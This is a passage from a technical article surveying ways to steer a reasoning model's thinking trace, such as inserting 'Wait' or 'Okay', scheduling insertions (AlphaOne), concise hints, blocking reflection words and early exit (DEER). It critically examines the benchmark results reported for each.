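Jin and colleagues' weak result for "Wait" is consistent with this if the word works only after an earlier statement. An experimenter could check by injecting "Wait" and "Because" into empty responses and finished wrong ones from the same model. Every response in Tsui's test contained an error, so the figure measures how often "Wait" leads to a repair, but not how often it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

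### Mid-Think and the opening word

The first word of a trace can matter even more than a word near its end. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, the software supplies an empty trace, which is an opening marker immediately followed by the end-of-thinking marker, and the model goes straight to its answer. In thinking mode, Qwen3's traces usually begin with "Okay".

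In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of these formats control the behaviour. They first measured attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In thinking mode, most of the attention from later tokens to the opening tokens went to "Okay". In non-thinking mode, it went to the line breaks after the end-of-thinking marker. Attention alone doesn't prove that a token causes the behaviour, so they also took the formats apart and ran Qwen3-8B on each version.

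| How the response begins | MATH500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Opening marker, then "Okay" | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% |
| "Okay" without the opening marker | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Empty trace, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |

Removing the marker that officially begins the trace made almost no difference as long as "Okay" was there. Adding "Okay" after an empty trace brought back much of the reasoning, but not all of it. The researchers built Mid-Think on this last combination, to get a moderate amount of reasoning from a frozen model:

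```
marker that opens the trace
(blank line)
end-of-thinking marker
(blank line)
an ordinary tag, such as "reason" in angle brackets
Okay
```

The model continues from "Okay", and the tag separates its reasoning from its answer. Other tags worked too. On MATH500, Qwen3-14B scored 92.1% this way, using an average of 2,589 tokens. It scored 94.4% with 4,904 tokens in full thinking mode and 86.3% with 899 tokens without thinking. Capping the reasoning at 5,000 tokens gave nearly the same accuracy, 92.2%, but took 4,136 tokens on average. Prompting for a shorter response gave 91.2% with 3,131 tokens.

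Mid-Think loses more accuracy on other tasks and models. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 49.7% with Mid-Think, closer to its score without thinking (40.8%) than to its score with thinking (65.9%). R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 85.6% to 72.6% on MATH500. The format also offers only one intermediate setting, so an operator can't use it to ask for slightly more or less reasoning.

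The most useful Mid-Think result for choosing words is that a word that helps one model can fail to help another. DASD-4B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, begins its traces with "We need" instead of "Okay". With "We" in the Mid-Think format, it scored 88.8% on MATH500, against 82.4% without thinking and 90.8% with full thinking. In the same position, "We" did not help Qwen3-8B, which scored 82.2%, about a point below its result without thinking. "Okay" raised that model's score to 92.3%. Neither word has much mathematical meaning, so the ten-point difference between them on Qwen3-8B must come from what the model learned to write after each one.

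### A learned replacement for "Wait"

Ringel and colleagues asked how much better than "Wait" a single token could be. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. They started with the embedding for "Wait" and adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions, rewarding correct answers and answers in the requested format. Training for each model took about five days on eight graphics processors.

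At test time, the software inserts the learned token where budget forcing would insert "Wait". With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and up to two continuations, "Wait" raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.4% to 79.7%, and the learned token raised it to 82.6%. The gap between the two was much wider for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with up to three continuations, where accuracy rose from 78.4% to 84.9% with "Wait" and to 93.8% with the learned token.

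In one of these traces, the model had calculated that an egg farmer earns $7,938 a week. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer of $294. The most common words after the token were similar, so it seems to work like "Wait", but more effectively. It also led to longer traces.

On GSM8K, then, "Wait" gives roughly a third to a half of the improvement that one inserted token can give. There may not be a better English word, because the learned embedding can take values that belong to no existing word, and it was trained on thousands of mathematics problems. On a set of logic and commonsense tasks, it beat "Wait" by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Neither token clearly helped the two Qwen-based models on AIME.

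The format reward complicates the comparison. The researchers first scored answers with a program that accepted only those in the requested box. By that measure, the learned token raised the 1.5B model's GSM8K score by almost 12 points, mostly because more answers were in the box. When they had another model check the answers that the program couldn't read, the gain shrank to 4.2 points. Formatting can't explain all of the improvement, since the 7B model put 99% of its answers in the box with or without the token and still improved by more than six points.

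Changing the scoring rule reversed the ranking of the ordinary phrases. Under the strict program, "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's score by 2.9 points and the critique sentence raised it by 3.6. Under the more lenient check, "Wait" raised the score by 1.3 points and the critique sentence lowered it by 1.6.

### A procedure for choosing a phrase

1. Collect the model's own transition words. Run it on a hundred or so typical questions without intervening, and count the words that open its traces and its reasoning steps. For a phrase that will replace the end-of-thinking marker, look especially at what the model writes when it has stated an answer and then carries on. Another way is to plant an error in a trace and note the next word. Several of the reasoning models that Tsui tested most often began with a correction word.

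2. Draw up a shortlist of four or five words that lead to different kinds of step, such as a check, a new approach and an explanation. Copy the model's capitals, spacing and punctuation, because "Wait" and "wait," can be different tokens. Inject each candidate into about twenty traces and read what follows. Drop any word after which the model stops, repeats itself or changes the question.

3. Compare the remaining words with the same trigger, number of injections and token limit. Include one control in which the model stops when it chooses and another in which the software blocks the stop but adds no string. The difference between the two controls is the effect of forcing the model to continue, and anything beyond that comes from the word. If the trigger is something other than an attempt to stop, the control is simply to let the trigger fire and add nothing.

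4. Choose the word on one set of questions and measure its benefit on another. The best of thirty phrases on a small test has usually had some luck, and Jin and colleagues' 50.56% for "Well" comes from the same problems on which they compared the phrases. Check whether answers are correct separately from whether they are in the right format.

5. Treat a lead of one or two questions as a tie, and settle it in favour of the word that gives shorter traces. A rotating list of words should count as one more candidate. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested rotation as a way to avoid loops, but when Jin and colleagues drew a conjunction at random for each response, the best of their three lists scored 26.11%. That list included "So", which had scored 49.44% alone.

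If no word beats the control in which the model stops by itself, it is better to inject nothing at that point. Training a token is unlikely to help, since Ringel and colleagues found no significant benefit from a trained token where the fixed words had failed.

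## Scheduling "Wait" through the trace

Budget forcing adds a word only when the model tries to stop. An operator can also insert "wait" throughout the trace, often at the start and less often later, and then make the model finish. *AlphaOne* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the average accuracy of three reasoning models and used fewer tokens. But the study capped every response at 8,192 tokens, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

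### The two phases

AlphaOne needs an estimate, made in advance, of the model's usual trace length. Zhang and colleagues ran each model on ten random questions from each test and averaged the lengths of its traces to get `N`. They multiplied `N` by a factor `α`, set to 1.4, to get a switch point `T = αN`.

Before the switch point, the software randomly adds "wait" after paragraph breaks, where reasoning models often write it on their own. For a break at token `t`, the probability of adding it is `1 − t/T`, which falls linearly from 1 to 0. After the switch point, the software stops adding "wait", and if the model generates one, the software replaces it with the end-of-thinking marker.

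```
T = alpha * N

repeat until the response ends:
    t = number of tokens generated so far
    candidate = next token the model picks
    if t >= T and candidate is "wait":
        candidate = end-of-thinking marker
    text = text + candidate
    if t < T and text ends with a paragraph break:
        with probability 1 - t/T: text = text + "wait"
```

Suppose a model's traces average 4,000 tokens. The switch point is then 5,600 tokens, and the probability of an insertion is 0.5 at token 2,800. If the model starts a new paragraph every 40 tokens, it reaches 140 paragraph breaks before the switch. The average probability over those breaks is 0.5, so we expect about 70 insertions, roughly 52 of them in the first 2,800 tokens.

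The paper's appendix does not scale the probability down further, so the method does insert "Wait" this often. In slides for a talk at Nvidia, Zhang and colleagues compared one model's responses to a single question and counted 23 "wait"s without intervention and 47 with AlphaOne.

### Why the model needs help to stop

The second phase exists because a model that has written "wait" many times keeps reflecting without further prompting, which Zhang and colleagues call slow thinking inertia. They found that the model became much less likely to produce the end-of-thinking marker, and that inserting the marker once often failed to stop it. On AIME24, R1-Distill-1.5B was still reasoning after the first inserted marker on 96.7% of problems, after the third on 60.0%, and after the fourth on 10.0%. On the easier MATH500, it was still reasoning after the first on 45.0% of problems.

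Wu had similar trouble with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which continued to reason even when instructed in the system prompt to answer directly. So anyone who forces a trace to end should check that the model has begun its answer. Adding a cue after the end-of-thinking marker may help, such as the "Final Answer:" that Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes used.

Zhang and colleagues removed the second phase to measure how much it contributes. The table gives accuracy and average output length on AIME24 and on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an easier American competition.

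| Model and test | Unmodified | First phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME24 | 23.3% (7,280 tokens) | 26.7% (7,929) | 30.0% (5,916) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, AMC23 | 57.5% (5,339) | 47.5% (6,903) | 70.0% (4,951) |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME24 | 46.7% (6,648) | 30.0% (7,666) | 50.0% (6,826) |
| R1-Distill-7B, AMC23 | 82.5% (4,624) | 75.0% (5,878) | 90.0% (4,397) |

The 46.7% for the unmodified 7B model comes from the paper's main results. The ablation lists 38.8%, which appears to be a copying error because that score and its token count match the 1.5B model's on a different test.

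With the first phase alone, three of the four scores were at least 15 points lower than with both phases. But the AIME24 responses in these runs averaged 7,666 and 7,929 tokens under a cap of 8,192, so most of them must have been cut off before the model could answer. The ablation shows that a model pushed to reflect needs a forced ending when its output is limited, but not whether the extra reflection would have led to wrong answers if the model had been allowed to finish.

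### Which schedule works best

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of setting the insertion probability before the switch point:

| Schedule | Probability at token `t` |
|---|---|
| Constant | the same value throughout |
| Linear rise | `t/T` |
| Exponential fall | `exp(−γt)`, with `γ = 0.3` |
| Linear fall | `1 − t/T` |

The linear fall gave the highest accuracy on AMC23 and on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They concluded that models do best when they think slowly first and quickly afterwards. For AIME24, the appendix lists the linear rise as best but describes the result as further support for thinking slowly first, so the linear rise is probably a mistake for the linear fall.

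The exponential schedule is harder to interpret. If `t` counts tokens, as it does in the other formulas, the probability drops to about six in a million by token 40, and the software would almost never insert the phrase. Even if `t` counted paragraph breaks, we would expect only about three insertions. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that this schedule also improved the 1.5B model, though less steadily than the linear decrease. If they ran the formula as printed, nearly all of that improvement came from the forced ending.

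They also varied the constant probability from 0 to 1. Results were poor at the extremes, including at 0.1, but decent over a wide range in between. This suggests that some insertions help, and that their exact distribution matters less than having a moderate number of them.

A second group tested a falling schedule in a different form. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, inserted no words but raised or lowered the model's scores for reflection words before each token was picked. Their own method makes the adjustment rise and fall in a repeating triangular wave with height `A` and period `C`:

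`δ(t) = A · |4 · ((t − C/4) mod C)/C − 2| − A`.

They compared it on R1-Distill-7B with a constant boost and with a linear decay from a strong boost to a penalty.

| Adjustment | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Constant boost | 85% | 40% | 33% | 83% |
| Linear decay | 87% | 45% | 33% | 87% |
| Repeating wave | 89% | 50% | 37% | 90% |

The linear decay did at least as well as the constant boost on every test, which supports the idea of reflecting more at the start. The wave did better still, but it led the linear decay by only one or two problems on AIME24, and Fan and colleagues describe searching for the best `A` and `C` on the test sets themselves, which would favour it. They also capped responses at 8,192 tokens.

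### Gains over the unmodified models

The main experiment covered AIME24, AMC23, MATH500, OlympiadBench, the undergraduate science problems of Minerva Math, and 400 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues compared AlphaOne with two other methods that need no training. One was the "Wait" half of budget forcing, which they applied about twice per response to models without s1's fine-tuning. The other was Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks the model to keep each thinking step to five words. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the six tests, in points.

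| Model | AlphaOne | Budget forcing without fine-tuning | Chain of Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.15 | +0.15 | +2.95 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +4.65 | +1.48 | +1.73 |
| QwQ-32B | +5.33 | +0.63 | +2.10 |

AlphaOne's advantage varies by benchmark. With it, QwQ-32B gained 13.3 points on AIME24 and 10.0 on AMC23, but lost 1.8 on Minerva Math and 0.8 on MATH500. With the 7B model, budget forcing scored 92.8% on MATH500, compared with 91.2% for AlphaOne.

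Some of the gains rest on very few problems. The 7B model's 3.3-point gain on AIME24 amounts to one problem, and its 7.5-point gain on AMC23 amounts to three. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiments with 32 runs, accuracy still rose from 21.1% to 30.3% on AIME24 and from 60.2% to 72.4% on AMC23. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 1.5B model's gains.

Fan and colleagues also ran budget forcing without fine-tuning, with worse results. R1-Distill-1.5B fell from 23% to 17% on AIME24 and from 63% to 45% on AMC23. The 7B model lost three points on MATH500, where Zhang and colleagues had found a gain of 5.2. This may be partly because Fan and colleagues added "Wait" after the end-of-thinking marker instead of replacing the marker, and their prompt asked for short, direct responses. In both experiments, the method also lengthened responses that already had little room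 under the cap.

### How much of the gain comes from the output cap

The grader marks a response wrong if it hits the length cap before reaching an answer, so a method that makes the model answer sooner can raise the score without improving the reasoning. If 60% of responses hit the cap, and the model would answer 15% of those correctly when forced to, forcing an answer adds nine percentage points to the score.

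The token limit clearly constrained the unmodified 1.5B model on AIME24, where its output averaged 7,280 tokens. AlphaOne also made the model finish earlier than the factor of 1.4 suggests, because the measured values of `N` were low. On AIME24, `N` was 4,130, which put the switch point at 5,782 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, the switch point was 3,041 tokens, less than half the model's usual output of 6,990. On all six tests, the switch point was lower than the average length of an unmodified response.

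Scores under looser token limits better show what the same models can do. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, ran both R1-Distill models as baselines for their own method. The 1.5B model averaged 16,776 tokens on AIME24, about twice AlphaOne's cap. *Enhancing Math Reasoning in Small-sized LLMs via Preview Difficulty-Aware Intervention* (2025) lists scores credited to DeepSeek, and most are close to those of Xia and colleagues. In the table, the capped scores for the 1.5B model are from the 32-run repeat.

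| Model and test | Unmodified, capped | AlphaOne, capped | Unmodified, Xia and colleagues | Unmodified, credited to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME24 | 21.1% | 30.3% | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| 1.5B, OlympiadBench | 37.9% | 44.6% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| 1.5B, AMC23 | 60.2% | 72.4% | – | 62.9% |
| 7B, AIME24 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 87.6% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
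| 7B, OlympiadBench | 50.4% | 55.7% | 59.6% | – |

On all three tests, the 7B model scores lower with AlphaOne than the unmodified model does under a looser limit. For the 1.5B model, the same comparison reduces AlphaOne's gain on AIME24 from 9.2 points to about two and eliminates its gain on MATH500. The scores come from different prompts and graders, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the tighter limit was lowering the unmodified models' scores.

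Chain of Draft's results are a further sign of this. Under the cap, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 79.2% to 81.4%. In the experiments of Xia and colleagues, which allowed longer responses, it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 60.2%. The size of that drop suggests the two groups implemented the prompt differently, but a method that shortens reasoning will also look better when long responses score zero.

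The results for different inserted words fit the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried eight words with AlphaOne on AMC23, using the 1.5B model, and the words that led to shorter responses generally led to higher scores. "Hmm" scored 72.5% with an average of 4,793 tokens, "Wait" 70.0% with 4,952, and "However" 55.0% with 5,902.

The cap does not explain everything. The 1.5B model's score on AMC23 stays almost ten points above the published one. AlphaOne also helped on grade-school problems in other languages, where responses averaged far below the cap. In German, for example, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.6% with responses of about 600 tokens. QwQ-32B solved four more of the 40 AMC23 problems, even though its responses averaged only 2,901 tokens, so at most about a third can have reached the cap.

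The missing comparison is with simply forcing the model to stop reasoning at, say, 7,000 tokens, without inserting "wait". Wu found that s1 could still answer some problems correctly with only a third of its original output, so this rule might recover many of the lost points. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues reran AlphaOne, so their work doesn't show how it would perform with a larger token budget.

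The cap matters even more for newer models, which tend to write longer traces. Under their cap, Fan and colleagues measured 37% for unmodified Qwen3-8B on AIME24, which their method raised to 43%. Xia and colleagues measured 76.0% for the unmodified model, with responses averaging 14,880 tokens. The 39-point gap between the two baselines may be partly due to the request for short answers, but it is much larger than the six points the method gained under the cap.

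### When a schedule is worth tuning

AlphaOne is most promising when the output limit is fixed and the model often reaches it. On AIME24, the 1.5B model with AlphaOne matched its accuracy under a looser limit while using about a third as many tokens. That saving matters to an operator who pays by the token or has to return an answer quickly. Raising the limit, where possible, is simpler and may gain more. Otherwise, a forced close is the next thing to try, since it needs no schedule and some serving software already supports it.

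The operator also needs to know roughly how long the model thinks on the kind of question it will receive. QwQ-32B's `N` ranged from 1,493 tokens on MATH500 to 4,915 on LiveCodeBench. With the MATH500 value, the switch would come at about 2,090 tokens, far too early for most programming tasks. AlphaOne therefore suits a service that receives similar questions better than a general chat service. Zhang and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of `α` worked, so a rough estimate of `N` may be good enough, but one or two unusually long traces can still skew an estimate from ten sample questions. The operator should also run the sample with a generous token limit, because traces cut off at the limit make `N` too small.

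Finally, the model has to use the words that the schedule relies on. The second phase acts only when the model writes "wait", so a model that rarely does, such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, could run past the switch point without triggering the forced ending. For such a model, the operator would have to replace the model's own reflection words or also set a hard limit on the trace's length.

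## Making the reasoning shorter

Much of AlphaOne's gain probably came from getting models to answer before they reached the output limit. Even without a limit, shorter reasoning costs less and gives the user an answer sooner, so several groups have tried to shorten it. They aim to reduce overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping or that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

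In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of its reasoning a model could leave out. They let R1-Distill-14B finish its traces, cut each trace at several points between 20% and 90% of the way through, and had the model answer from the part before each cut. At least one of these early answers was correct on about 75% of the AIME24 problems, and on 36.7% the model answered correctly from a cut in the first half. An operator can't expect savings this large, because picking the best place to cut requires knowing the answer. The possible savings also depend on the task. With only the first fifth of its reasoning, the model kept 60.8% of its correct answers on MATH500 but 35.1% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would keep about 25%.

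### Repeating a hint to be brief

*ConciseHint* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly inserts the words "make answer concise!" while the model reasons. After the model writes a segment of text, the software places the hint inside that segment, and the model continues from the end of the edited text. Separate rules set the length of each segment and the hint's position within it.

If the output so far is `l` tokens long, the length of the next segment is

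`τ = 128 + 0.2 · l`.

The first segment has 128 tokens, the second about 154 and the third about 184. Not counting hints, the output after `n` segments is `640 · (1.2^n − 1)` tokens long. A 2,000-token trace therefore contains about 7 hints, or one for every 290 tokens, while an 11,600-token trace contains about 16, or one for every 725. Tang and colleagues space the hints out because a model that is still reasoning after thousands of tokens is probably working on a hard problem, and they assume that less of the reasoning can be cut on hard problems.

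Replacing this rule with a hint every 64 tokens lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME24 from 67.00% to 45.33%. In one response, the model worked out a rotation of 135 degrees and then stopped without giving a final answer. On GSM8K, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. With a hint every 128 tokens, accuracy on AIME24 fell less, to 63.33%.

The hint's position, counted in tokens from the start of the segment, is

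`p = τ · min((τ − 128)/1024, 0.8)`.

In the first segment, `p` is 0, so the hint goes at the beginning. After 1,000 tokens of output, the next segment is 328 tokens long and the hint goes about 64 tokens in. From 4,096 tokens onward, the hint goes four-fifths of the way through the segment, which leaves at least 189 tokens of ordinary reasoning between the hint and the next word the model writes.

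Without that gap, when the software always put the hint at the end of the segment, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 55.25% to 43.03%, and its average token use fell from 3,808 to 1,550. The model either ended its thinking almost at once or repeated what it had written since the previous hint. Jin and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Llama after the phrase "Keep reasoning." A command seems to be safer when the model doesn't have to continue directly from it.

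Putting the hint at the start of every segment avoids this problem and scored slightly higher, at 56.46%. However, it requires more computation, because each token's stored values depend on the text before it and the model must reprocess everything after the hint. Moving the hint toward the end reduces that work but doesn't improve the answers. Since a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, an operator who cares mostly about accuracy could keep the hint at the start.

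The table compares the hints with two prompts on Qwen3-4B. The longer prompt asks the model to fit its answer to the question and adds, "The lower the complexity, the more concise your answer should be." Token counts include the question and the hints.

| Method | GSM8K | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.81% (2,381 tokens) | 64.33% (11,634) | 53.13% (7,463) |
| Prompt "Be concise." | 94.60% (1,597) | 64.33% (10,929) | 54.04% (6,201) |
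| Longer prompt | 94.56% (1,263) | 63.67% (10,755) | 52.32% (5,236) |
| Hints | 94.74% (1,213) | 66.67% (10,523) | 48.12% (4,319) |
| Longer prompt and hints | 94.75% (839) | 67.00% (9,255) | 51.62% (3,150) |

On GSM8K, the hints halved the output with almost no loss of accuracy, but the longer prompt did nearly as well and needs no access to the trace. Tang and colleagues' main result, a 65% reduction, comes from using both. On GPQA, the hints alone lowered accuracy by five points. Adding the prompt recovered most of that loss while making the responses even shorter, so shorter responses can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's GPQA score, by contrast, rose from 56.87% to 57.98% with hints alone, while its output fell by 35%.

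R1-Distill-14B's score on AIME24 fell from 63.00% to 58.67% with the prompt and hints together. Raising the base interval from 128 to 512 tokens brought it back to 62.33%. An operator who knows the questions will be hard should therefore start with a longer interval.

A prompt can shorten a model's reasoning, but it is a poor way to set an exact length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on GSM8K when the prompt set a target of 256, and 735 when the target was 1,024.

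Tang and colleagues also trained the hint's embeddings on concise solutions to grade-school problems, much as Ringel and colleagues trained a replacement for "Wait". With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the ordinary hint reduced the output from 2,458 tokens to 1,237, and the trained one to 742. Accuracy fell from 90.87% to 90.04% with the ordinary hint and to 88.01% with the trained one. Mixing the two sets of embeddings in different proportions gives lengths in between.

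ConciseHint needs only raw text completion. The published algorithm does not check for the end-of-thinking marker, so it can insert a hint into the answer. An implementation can prevent this by no longer inserting hints once the marker appears.

### Blocking the reflection words

NoWait does the opposite of adding "Wait". It prevents the model from writing "Wait" or similar words, and inserts nothing. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, built it in three steps:

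1. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the problems of AIME 2025, split the traces at paragraph breaks, and collected the most frequent reflection words. The published list has 17, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "maybe", "again", "now" and "any".
2. For each model they tested, they searched the vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, such as "Wait" with a capital or a leading space. They then removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".
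3. During generation, they gave each remaining token a large negative score, so the model almost never picked it.

The second step needs care because "know" contains "now", "many" contains "any" and "distribution" contains "but". A filter that only matched substrings would also remove these words, which have nothing to do with reflection.

Blocking a word doesn't stop a model from expressing the same idea in another language. In one published trace, a model describing a video of a pendulum used the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences. All three English words were blocked. Wang and colleagues present this trace as more straightforward than the original, which was almost five times as long. But in the shorter trace the model only describes the video and states the answer, while in the original it at least considered whether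 energy was conserved.

Wang and colleagues report that NoWait shortens traces by at most 27% to 51%, depending on the type of task. The largest cuts were on questions about images. On the mathematics problems in their main experiment, traces were 13% to 31% shorter. The table shows accuracy before and after blocking. They class the last five models in it as distilled, meaning trained on another model's traces.

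| Model | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | – |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 69.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | 59.6% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
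| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | 53.5% → 76.3% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | 54.1% → 42.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | 49.1% → 40.9% |

The distilled models lost little accuracy on AMC23 but a lot on AIME25. Qwen3-4B's 76.3% on GPQA is probably a mistake, because it is higher than any other score in that column, including those of the 32B model. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, also lost accuracy on the EMMA-mini test, falling from 34.8% to 27.5% while its output shrank by 60%.

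Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning don't need the reflection words, while distilled models depend on them. Their figures support this less firmly than they seem to. On AIME25, the unmodified 14B, 8B and 4B models all scored higher than the unmodified 32B model, which is unexpected within one model family. With the reflection words blocked, the four scores rank in order of model size. If the 32B model's baseline was unusually low, its small loss is weak evidence that its training made the difference. It also lost six points on GPQA, about as many as the 14B and 8B models.

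### Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

Yang and colleagues leave the reflection words alone and use them as triggers. Their method is called DEER, for dynamic early exit in reasoning:

```
repeat until the trace closes:
    generate until the model writes "Wait"
    trial = answer generated from the text so far + "Final Answer"
    C = mean probability of the top token at each position in trial
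    if C > threshold:
        replace "Wait" with the end-of-thinking marker
    else:
        throw trial away and continue after "Wait"
```

Suppose the trial answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Their mean is 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 would end the reasoning. On MATH500, thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results. At 0.9, the model stopped too early and accuracy dropped, while at 1.0 it stopped too late.

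DEER shortened the output of four R1-Distill models by about 30% to 43% across MATH500, AMC23, GPQA and AIME24, and raised their average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The published version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), covers eleven models and ten benchmarks, and reports that output shrank by 19.1% to 80.1% while accuracy rose by 0.3% to 5.0%.

The gains in the 2025 experiments were measured against weak baselines. The unmodified 7B model scored 26.7% on AIME24, about half of what other groups have measured, and the 1.5B model scored 5.6% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its responses must have ended without a usable answer. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, warns that this can cause endless repetition. If the R1-Distill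 models were also looping, DEER would have raised their scores just by making them answer. In one example from the paper, the unmodified model found the right answer early but kept checking it and never gave a final answer.

With R1-Distill-14B, using "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" as the trigger word for checking raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.6%, but made the output about a fifth longer. "Alternatively" appears less often and usually after a longer piece of reasoning, so the model's reasoning was more complete when it gave a trial answer. DEER worked less well on QwQ-32B, which made three additional errors. That model sometimes kept reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker, as Zhang and colleagues found with other models.

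*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) later compared DEER with a better baseline. It tested several methods on Qwen3 models with random sampling, three runs per test and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The paper's own method also pauses at reflection words, then gives the question and the trace to the same model in a separate prompt and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for whether the reasoning is sufficient. It stops the reasoning only if the score is 100. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MATH500, AMC23, GPQA and OlympiadBench.

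| Model | Unmodified | NoWait | DEER | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% (6,510 tokens) | 79.1% (4,832) | 79.3% (4,532) | 81.0% (4,428) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% (5,761) | 83.2% (4,584) | 83.0% (4,367) | 84.8% (3,748) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% (5,638) | 83.3% (4,285) | 83.1% (4,318) | 84.6% (4,010) |

NoWait and DEER each cut token use by 20% to 30% and lowered scores by one to three points. With NoWait, the 32B model lost slightly more than the 14B one, which is further evidence against a sharp divide between the two kinds of training. The sufficiency score did best, but the researchers were testing their own method.

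DEER's main weakness is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues noticed this with Qwen3 and also required the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker after its trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues removed that requirement, accuracy on MATH500 fell. Using the marker alone worked better than using confidence alone.

Long answers cause another problem because the average includes many tokens that are nearly certain whatever the solution, such as those in the last line of a program. An essay has no short trial answer to measure. DEER therefore suits questions whose answer is a number or a letter, and it requires access to token probabilities.

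Using fewer tokens doesn't always make a response faster, because the trial answers also take time. Yang and colleagues found that DEER cut waiting time by 43% to 47% when running without specialised serving software. In Xiang and colleagues' setup, DEER raised the average time on AMC23 from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds, because every response in a batch had to wait for the others before each check.

### Closing the trace with a sentence

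All of these methods can fail to end a trace. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that never produced the end-of-thinking marker on a noticeable share of prompts and scored close to zero when their reasoning had no length limit. The usual safeguard is to force the trace to close at an upper limit, as in budget forcing, and the wording of the forced close can matter a lot.

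Qwen's guide gives a sentence for ending Qwen3's reasoning. It mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now," followed by the end-of-thinking marker. The example in vLLM's guide uses nearly the same words. Qwen recommends a thinking budget of more than 1,024 tokens.

The clearest figures on wording come from an informal test in *Handle reasoning budget* by pwilkin (2026), the developer who added reasoning budgets to llama.cpp. pwilkin ran Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

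| Setting | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 93% |
| Reasoning switched off | 88% |
| Budget of 400 or 1,000 tokens, with a closing message | 89% |
| Budget, with no message | 79% |

The message said that the reasoning budget was used up and that the model needed to answer. Limited reasoning was nine points worse than no reasoning without the message and only about a point better with it, so the message mostly prevented the loss caused by limiting the reasoning.

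An abrupt cut can fall in the middle of a calculation, putting the marker after text it would never follow in training. The model may then treat the unfinished calculation as settled, or continue it in the answer. A closing message completes the trace, so an answer naturally comes next. This explanation is plausible but untested, since pwilkin compared one message with none. One llama.cpp user did report that a very small Qwen3.5 model sometimes kept thinking after the marker, and that this happened less when the message ended with a line break.

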